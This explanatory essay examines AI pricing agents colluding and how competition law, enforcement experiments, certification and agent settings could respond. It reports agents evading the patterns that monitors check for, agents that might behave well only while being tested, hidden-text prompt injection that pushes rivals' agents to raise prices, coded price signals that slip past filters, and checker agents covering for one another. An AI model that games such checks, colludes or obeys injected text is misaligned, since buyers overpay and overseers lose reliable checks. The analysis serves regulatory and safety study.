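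Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect sanctions to deter collusion if their cost, multiplied by the chance of incurring them, at least equals the extra profit from colluding. But reading the rules wasn't enough to make the agents comply. The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It also sent the agents a notice every round describing what it was checking for and how to recover, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of this advice.

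It is also unclear how much buyers gained, because the main results concern specialisation, dominance and profit rather than price. The experiment set out to replicate an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which one agent often made about 80 units of a product and the other about 5. With the earlier experiment's demand, and unit costs of 40 and 50, competing firms would make about 47 and 27 units. The 80–5 split counts as severe division, but total output is higher, so the price would be 57.50 instead of about 63. The division score therefore can't establish that buyers were harmed here, although dividing a market usually hurts them.

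The enforcement program looked for much the same patterns that the study used to measure success. Agents that learned to avoid those patterns could score well while coordinating in some other way, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise.

### Blocking a price

A regulator could also step in before a price takes effect. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, 2026) compared three ways of doing this in a two-seller pricing game. The overseer could record an agent's prices, give the agent one chance to revise a price, or veto the price.

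The best method depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while a chance to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three methods. Anto and Vazquez conclude from the agents' notes that GPT-5.4 mini treated the limit as a boundary and priced just under it, while DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated it as a target to go beyond.

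A limit set above the competitive price therefore leaves room for an agent like GPT-5.4 mini to overcharge. A tighter limit might fix this, but the authority would then be close to setting the price itself, as Turner feared courts would have to do. The authority would also have to know which models firms were using, and check again whenever the models changed.

### Certifying agents before use

Riemer and colleagues proposed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning requiring firms to show that an agent prices competitively before they let it make market decisions. The designer of a test market sets costs and demand, and so can calculate the competitive price. An authority watching a real market seldom knows costs and demand well enough to do this. The test can also take place before any buyer has overpaid.

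Certification also partly answers Breyer's objection that courts have no remedy they could enforce, because a developer can change a program and repeat the test, which is impossible with a human sales director. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found across nine models that reading agents' stated reasoning was not sufficient by itself.

Riemer and colleagues showed that such a change is possible. They built an adjustment from the model's internal activity at moments that had raised or lowered later profits, and applied it while the model reasoned. This lowered the price from 1.67 to 1.49, closer to the competitive level than it was under any of their prompts telling agents to maximize profit. Reversing the adjustment raised the price to 1.77, so a dishonest firm could use the same technique to raise prices after its agent had passed a test.

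They would therefore tie a certificate to a fixed prompt and cancel it if the firm retrained or adjusted the model. A certificate for the model alone would be of little use, because the wording of a prompt can change prices. Test markets would have to stay secret and change often so developers could not train agents to pass them. An agent might still recognise a test and compete only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during inspections.

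Critics reply that small simulated markets leave out too much, and that certification would forbid software from doing what managers may lawfully do. Riemer and colleagues argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is hard to achieve, which may not be true for AI agents. They also found that random changes in demand of up to 50 per cent hardly affected their agents' profits. But those agents could see each other's prices, so the finding is weak evidence about markets with secret discounts.

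Riemer and colleagues admit that an adequate certification will be difficult to design. One problem is setting the competitive benchmark. Garra's third seller lowered it from 1.47 to 1.39, so a certifier who wrongly assumed two sellers could pass an agent that overcharged by 6 per cent. Because agents can overcharge without earning much, Riemer and colleagues would require prices near the competitive level as well as no excess profit.

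The choice of test market can also decide the result. Tran and Yu trained small language models to trade a financial asset and scored them on a scale where 0 means competition and 1 means a cartel. One model scored 0.05 in a market with little other trading and 1.18 in a busier one. It did not respond to its rival in either market, and it traded the same way when it had no rival. A certifier would therefore pass the model or accuse it of collusion depending on which of the two markets was used for the test.

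Testing an agent only against copies of itself would miss the effects Lee observed from mixing models. Four sellers choosing from ten models can form 715 line-ups, and varying the prompts, costs or number of sellers would add more cases to test. A certificate for one product and region would need fewer tests than one for general use, but firms would have to renew it more often.

### From simulated penalties to real ones

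Damages and enforced sanctions change what agents earn from coordinating, a new competitor changes the market, and vetoes restrict the prices agents can charge. Warnings and written prohibitions change only the agents' instructions. Prices under them ranged from near cost to near the monopoly level, which is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone. The case for changing incentives is stronger, although some penalties, such as the warden's fines, did not work.

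The penalties that worked were also unusually easy for the agents to learn from. Garra's regulator knew the exact competitive price and deducted the expected damages every period, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program usually acted within about five rounds. Portugal, by contrast, fined its banks six years after their exchange ended, and the fines later lapsed. An agent that looks only at recent profits would not connect such a fine with its prices. The firm would have to build the expected penalty into the agent's goal, which it will do only if it believes the authority will catch it.

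The evidence for adding competitors depends less on these simulations, because economists have long expected coordination to be harder with more sellers. The evidence for damages comes from seven runs per prompt with one model. Garra's experiments cost about $100 in model fees, so an authority could cheaply repeat them with other models, more sellers and fines imposed years later.

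## How exchange rules would apply to populations of AI agents

A fine can change how an AI agent sets prices only if somebody has to pay it, and competition law puts duties on firms and people, not on programs. Its treatment of an exchange between agents therefore depends on whom they work for. An exchange between agents that set fares for rival airlines links two firms, but the law on agreements between firms does not cover exchanges between agents that sell seats for the same airline, because those agents belong to one firm.

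### Who answers for an agent's messages

Lawyers already use "agent" for a person who acts on somebody else's behalf, and European law treats employees differently from outside providers. A firm is automatically liable for what its employees do. Wathelet (2015) advised the Court of Justice in *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet delivered on 3 December 2015* that an employee with authority to act for a firm can make it liable even if no senior manager knew. An outside provider is normally a separate firm, and its client is liable for what it does only in some circumstances.

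The case that prompted this advice, *VM Remonts* (2016), began when the Latvian city of Jūrmala invited bids to supply food to schools. Pārtikas kompānija set its own prices and sent its draft bid to legal advisers, who passed it to a subcontractor. The subcontractor did not tell Pārtikas that it was also preparing bids for two competitors, and one of its employees used the Pārtikas draft as a guide for them. One competitor's bid was about 5 per cent below Pārtikas's, and the other's was about 5 per cent below that. Latvia's competition authority fined all three bidders.

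The Court of Justice held that a client can answer for an independent provider in three situations, which Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, quotes in full:

- the provider was in fact acting under the client's direction or control;
- the client knew what its competitors and the provider were trying to achieve, and meant to contribute;
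- the client could reasonably have foreseen their conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

A client does not meet the condition about knowledge if the provider used its confidential data for competitors without telling it.

The European Commission's guidelines place pricing software in the first situation, comparing an algorithm to an employee or a consultant working under a firm's direction or control (quoted in Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI*). If an airline runs its own pricing agent, the agent's messages therefore probably count as the airline's, even if its managers did not know about them. But the guidelines are an enforcer's view, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on an AI agent.

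A vendor that runs the agent for its clients looks more like the Latvian subcontractor. An airline that writes the agent's instructions and can switch it off probably controls the prices the agent sets, but it may have no control over what the vendor does with the airline's data.

Sanchez-Graells doubts that the foreseeability condition can ever apply to an outside provider. The Court of Justice adapted the condition from *Anic*, where the firm had attended cartel meetings and could judge from them what the others would do, whereas a client that attended no meetings could only guess. This objection seems weaker for AI agents, because models in published experiments have proposed fixing prices unprompted, and a firm can test its own agent before using it. But a firm that knows agents sometimes collude does not necessarily foresee a particular exchange. A court that treated this general knowledge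 as foresight would come close to the automatic liability that the Court of Justice refused to impose.

Wathelet would have required the client to prove that it had taken precautions. The Italian government argued that Pārtikas was negligent because it had not forbidden its advisers to work for competitors or reuse its draft. The Court adopted neither test. But a firm that hires an AI vendor could easily put both prohibitions in the contract, which would help it show that it had not accepted the risk.

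American courts also hold companies responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, even if the company forbade it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's antitrust conviction although its purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions. By analogy, telling an AI agent not to collude would probably do little to protect a firm in court.

### When no person read the exchange

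Suppose two airlines' agents settle on a fare and no manager ever reads the log. The airlines may be responsible for what their agents do, but the law also requires some form of agreement or knowledge. According to Wathelet, a firm must have taken part in a concerted practice deliberately. It need not have known that it was breaking the law, but it must have been impossible for it not to know that its conduct restricted competition.

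A court could treat whatever a firm's AI agent read as information the firm received, just as if a sales director had read it in an email. In *Eturas*, a travel agency could defend itself by showing that it had not opened a message about discounts. An airline could hardly use that defence if its log showed that its agent had read a rival's message and then changed the fare.

A stricter court might look for a person who knew enough. A manager who noticed that fares rose after every exchange and left the agent running would be a strong candidate, as would one who switched off the logs to avoid finding out.

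An OECD report of November 2025 suggests that authorities may need to examine how a firm designed and supervised its system, instead of relying only on evidence of explicit intent. Prompers and colleagues also expect enforcers to ask whether the firm could have predicted or prevented the collusion. This broader test would be easier to apply to a program, but it is close to negligence, which fits awkwardly with a law about knowing cooperation, and adopting it may require new legislation.

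In the United States, when one agent offers to charge a certain fare if the other does, and the other accepts, their exchange has the form of an agreement. If both messages count as the firms' own, a civil claim under Section 1 could plausibly succeed without proof that a person read them. A criminal case would be much harder. After *Gypsum*, a jury cannot simply presume intent from an effect on prices, so prosecutors would probably need to find someone who knew about the exchange.

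### Agents inside one firm

*Copperweld* (1984) sets the other limit. Copperweld owned all of Regal, a maker of steel tubing. When a former Regal officer set up a competitor, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company due to supply the competitor's tubing mill, and the supplier withdrew. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other and awarded about $2.5 million in damages, which were then tripled under antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1.

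The Court reasoned that an agreement is dangerous because it joins economic power that used to serve separate interests. A company's officers, divisions and wholly owned subsidiaries have no such separate interests. The Court compared a parent and its subsidiary to a team of horses with a single driver.

It also admitted that this leaves a "gap", because Section 1 applies to two firms acting together but not to a single firm that has their combined market power and can restrain trade just as much. Congress accepted the gap because constant scrutiny of what each firm does alone might discourage vigorous competition. Section 2 still applies if the single firm threatens to monopolize a market, and the authorities can challenge the acquisitions that made it so large.

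The same reasoning should cover AI agents, although the case did not involve AI. A hotel group that wholly owns two brands could let the brands' pricing agents share every rate and plan, even if the brands advertise against each other. A company with a thousand agents could let them all read one another's notes.

Whether agents count as one firm depends on whose interests they serve, not on who owns the computers. Four rival hotels remain separate firms even if one vendor runs agents for all of them. A similar problem arises when a property manager's software sets rents for competing owners. The Supreme Court left open whether a parent and a subsidiary it only partly owns count as one firm.

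Section 1 therefore does not require a company to keep its own agents apart, but the company may still want to. Suppose an airline uses one agent to plan aircraft repairs and another to check the plans. If the two can communicate freely, the checker may learn to overlook problems that would make the planner's job harder. The airline could separate them to make the checks more reliable, but competition law gives no guidance on how much separation is needed.

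### Four car-hire firms

Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood hire out similar cars at the same airport, and each uses its own AI agent to set prices. They all charge €50 a day, the competitive price, but together they would earn the most if they all charged €60. The table applies the existing rules to five ways their agents might reach that price. No court has decided these cases, so the entries are inferences from the rules.

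| What happens | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| One agent tells another next week's price | Restriction by object | Section 1 if the rival agrees; Section 5 if it doesn't |
| An agent posts a current price and the others match it | No rule | No rule |
| A vendor's shared memory passes on clients' current data | Concerted practice if the clients knew or accepted the risk | Section 1 if the clients agreed to the pooling |
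| A vendor trains one model on the firms' old records | Probably a test of effects | Probably the rule of reason |
| Identical models exchange nothing | No rule | No rule |

In the first case, Alder's agent messages Birch's on Friday that it will charge €60 from Monday. Under *T-Mobile Netherlands*, a single contact can be enough to establish a concerted practice, and Birch's agent doesn't have to reply. A careful company would program its agent to openly reject such messages and alert a lawyer. It might also reset the agent to an earlier state, since an agent that has read a rival's plan can't reliably ignore it.

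In the United States, the outcome depends more on what Birch does. If its agent accepts, the two firms have fixed a price. If it says nothing but charges €60 on Monday, the message and the matching increase are evidence of an agreement. If it stays at €50, there is no agreement, and the FTC would have to pursue Alder for inviting one.

A posted price is different because customers can use it. If Alder's agent puts €60 on its website and drivers can book at that price, the other agents may read it and follow within a minute. Announcing future prices is riskier. In a European Commission example, four suppliers with 70 per cent of a market announce prices months before customers can order and keep revising them, while their executives comment in public on how competitors should change theirs. Under the guidelines, a public statement is a restriction by object if it does not clearly benefit customers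 but the firm uses it to tell rivals how to act or how it will respond to them. A notice on Alder's website that it will return to €50 unless everybody charges €60 would fit that description.

A public page can also carry a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent will read, for instance in tiny white letters on a white background. Prompers and colleagues describe competitors using such text to get each other's agents to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. Customers can't read it, so it should count as a private message. If Alder does this alone and Birch's agent obeys, Birch may be more a victim than a participant, at least until it finds out.

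The vendor's shared memory raises the problem from *VM Remonts*. Suppose Alder and Birch rent their agents from the same vendor, whose system saves notes that all its clients' agents can read. A note from Birch's account records that 95 per cent of Birch's cars are booked for next week. Alder's agent finds the note and raises Alder's price.

Birch may escape liability because its provider used its data without telling it. That excuse is weaker if the vendor's terms of service describe the shared memory. The vendor could also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld a fine on a consultancy that played an essential role in a cartel, even though it did not sell the product, according to Mondaq's *Consultancy Firms Not Immune From Cartel Fines*. In the United States, the arrangement resembles the runtime use of rivals' data that RealPage agreed to stop in a settlement,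 but the settlement does not bind other vendors.

Training on old records is harder to judge. In this version, the vendor trains one model on bookings at least a year old from all four firms, then gives each firm a copy that receives only that firm's current data and public prices. The European Commission is more favorable to data pools that are necessary for a benefit to consumers, use old or aggregated data, and restrict access. But its example assumes a market with many firms, and this airport has only four.

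The firms can't simply copy RealPage's 12-month limit either. The Justice Department stressed that the terms depended on the facts of the rental industry, where only about 7 per cent of leases last longer than a year. Car hire usually lasts days, but demand is seasonal, so last August's bookings may be a good predictor of this August's. An authority could test whether the pooled records matter by comparing the shared model's prices with those of a model trained on one firm's records alone.

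If the four firms independently buy the same model and give it only their own data and public prices, and the model settles on a price of €60, neither Section 1 nor Article 101 applies. That would change if the firms had agreed to buy the same product, or if the vendor had promised each of them that the others would follow its advice.

AI agents might not need similar data to coordinate, since similar instructions could be enough. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Google Gemini agents choose how much to make of two products without exchanging messages. The agents specialised in different products within two rounds when told to focus on efficiency, but took five rounds to specialise partly when told to dominate the market. The evidence is thin because the experiment used one model and ran ten rounds per prompt, and specialising does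 not prove that buyers paid more. Still, managers at rival firms could each tell their agents to focus on efficiency without consulting one another, and a rule on information exchange would not cover them.

Jain and Kiran would require firms to disclose their prompts. Disclosure would help an authority explain the high price but would not make the price illegal. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) says algorithmic collusion is a significant risk whether or not the developer or user intended it, which fits this case.

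### Faster responses

The car-hire agents can check one another's websites every minute, which makes a price cut much less profitable. In the four-firm market from the first section, a firm that slightly undercuts the rest gains about €270 if they take a week to respond. If they respond within an hour and sales are spread evenly over the week, it gains about €1.60.

The formula from that section shows how much difference this makes. The assumptions are the same as before: a euro next week is worth 90 cents now, and the price falls permanently to cost once rivals respond.

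| Time until rivals respond to a cut | Most firms that could sustain the joint price |
|---|---|
| Three weeks | 3 |
| One week | 10 |
| One day | 66 |
| One hour | About 1,600 |

A market of 1,600 firms is unlikely to collude. The formula assumes that the firms have already reached the joint price and that all of them see every price cut. Students in four-firm markets who could not communicate mostly failed to reach that price, although they saw every price. Faster repricing helps agents keep a high price more than it helps them reach one.

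Alder could make its agent wait a day before responding to rivals' prices but let it respond at once to its own costs and bookings. If only Alder did this, the others could follow its increases at little risk, much as rivals may have done when Coles Express lost its petrol price feed. A delay for all four firms would avoid that problem, but the rules on information exchange don't require one. The firms would also be unwise to arrange one themselves, since agreeing on when to change prices counts as an agreement about pricing.

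### From legal tests to settings

A company could turn most of the European Commission's tests for information exchanges into settings for its agents. The limits below adapt the law to agents and are not themselves legal requirements.

| What the law looks at | Question | Possible limit on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it reveal future prices, output or reactions to rivals? | Block such messages to anyone but a customer who needs a quote |
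| Age | Can it still reveal a plan or a price cut? | At runtime, allow only the firm's own data and public data |
| Aggregation | Can a reader work out one firm's figures? | Set a minimum number of contributors and restrict repeated queries |
| Audience | Can customers read it as easily as rivals? | Ban hidden text, and ignore instructions found on rivals' pages |
| Intermediary | Can a third party pass it on? | Keep a separate memory for each client |

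The Commission's practice of measuring the age of data in pricing cycles is one of several legal tests that work badly when applied directly to AI agents. If agents reprice every hour, yesterday's data are 24 cycles old, yet yesterday's bookings for next week still show how full Birch's car park will be. A better measure for agents is how long a record remains useful for predicting a rival's conduct or detecting a price cut.

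Averages also conceal individual prices less well when a program can ask many questions. Suppose a database reports that the four firms charge €56 on average, and that the three firms other than Birch charge €54 on average. Neither answer includes Birch's price, but an agent can calculate it as 4 × €56 − 3 × €54 = €62. A limit applied to each answer separately would not prevent this, so the database has to keep track of what each agent has already asked.

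The content limit is probably the easiest to evade. A filter for words about future prices would miss a code hidden in the last digits of posted prices, much as airlines used footnotes to link fares. A company can reduce this risk by making its agent round prices to the nearest euro. The limit would also have to cover every place where the agent can write, including public forums. Prompers and colleagues mention a thread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which agents argued for forming cartels.

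Some rivals have good reasons to share data, and the European Commission describes a way to do it. When essential medicines are repeatedly in short supply, their makers could send stock, capacity and production figures to a consultant, who would return only aggregated results so that each maker could adjust its output. The makers would avoid discussing prices, document their contacts, and stop sharing data once the shortage was no longer urgent. An AI agent could do the consultant's job if it had no other clients in the industry and kept no data afterwards.

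### Groups that are meant to cooperate

Many groups of AI agents exist to work together, and most don't set prices for rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes collusion from two other failures: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Limits on messages may reduce collusion but make the other two worse. For example, two warehouse robots that can't share their routes may block the same aisle.

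In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) expect all three failures in a market where AI agents negotiate copyright licences for creators and users. They propose supervising these agents through legal rules, technical protocols and institutions. A ban on messages would make no sense in this market, because buyers and sellers must exchange offers. A narrower limit, similar to those in competition law, would stop the agents of competing photographers from telling one another the lowest fee they will accept.

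Inside one company, the closest parallel to a cartel is a group of agents that are supposed to check one another but cover up mistakes instead. Drexler (2025) argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people could get reliable answers even from very capable systems they don't trust, as long as those systems can't collude. Several systems would propose answers, others would look for faults, and people would choose between the results. The argument comes from an earlier technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*.

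The conditions that Drexler thinks make collusion harder overlap with those in economics: many participants, few channels of communication, little shared knowledge and few repeated decisions. Drexler adds that the systems should differ in their training, information and goals, and that one dissenter should be enough to expose the rest. Rival firms meet every week, so competition law can do little to reduce repetition. A company can reduce it more among its own checkers by giving each one a single case and no memory of earlier ones.

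Suppose each of five checkers has a 50 per cent chance of missing a deceptive answer. If they differ enough to make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, the chance is still 50 per cent.

Critics reply that very capable systems may find a way to cooperate if they would all gain from it, perhaps by predicting one another without communicating. Drexler answers that such systems would also recognise that collusion is risky when some of the others have opposing goals. Neither side has proved its case for systems far more capable than people. The pricing experiments are only a modest warning. Using models from different companies did not reliably lower prices, but Drexler also calls for different goals and information, and claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion.

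Competition authorities can also compare a suspicious price with an estimate of the competitive price. A company that has five AI agents review an aircraft repair plan has no equivalent figure. If all five approve the plan, they may have colluded or the plan may be good. The company could plant known errors in some plans and count how many the agents report, but that tests only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

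Fines and informers also depend on human interests. A bank that confesses to taking part in a cartel can avoid a fine, and Prompers and colleagues note that European fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. An executive may fear prison. But an AI agent owns nothing and can't go to prison. A company could train its agents to report one another, but it would have to check the reports, because an agent rewarded for every accusation has a reason to make false ones.

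In one respect, AI agents are much easier to investigate than sales directors, who can meet without leaving notes and whose conversations nobody can rerun. A company can record every message its agents send, restore the agents to an earlier state, remove one message and see whether they still choose the same price. In the car-hire example, this could show whether Birch's agent would have charged €60 without Alder's message. Repeating the test many times would help separate the message's effect from chance.

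This works only if the company has kept the model version, instructions, memory and data that the agent used. If a vendor has since replaced the model, the test may be impossible. Prompers and colleagues advise companies to keep audit logs, but a message log alone would not be enough to rerun the decision. A legal duty to preserve the rest for a few years would help authorities more than many of the message limits above, although companies would have to store large amounts of confidential data.
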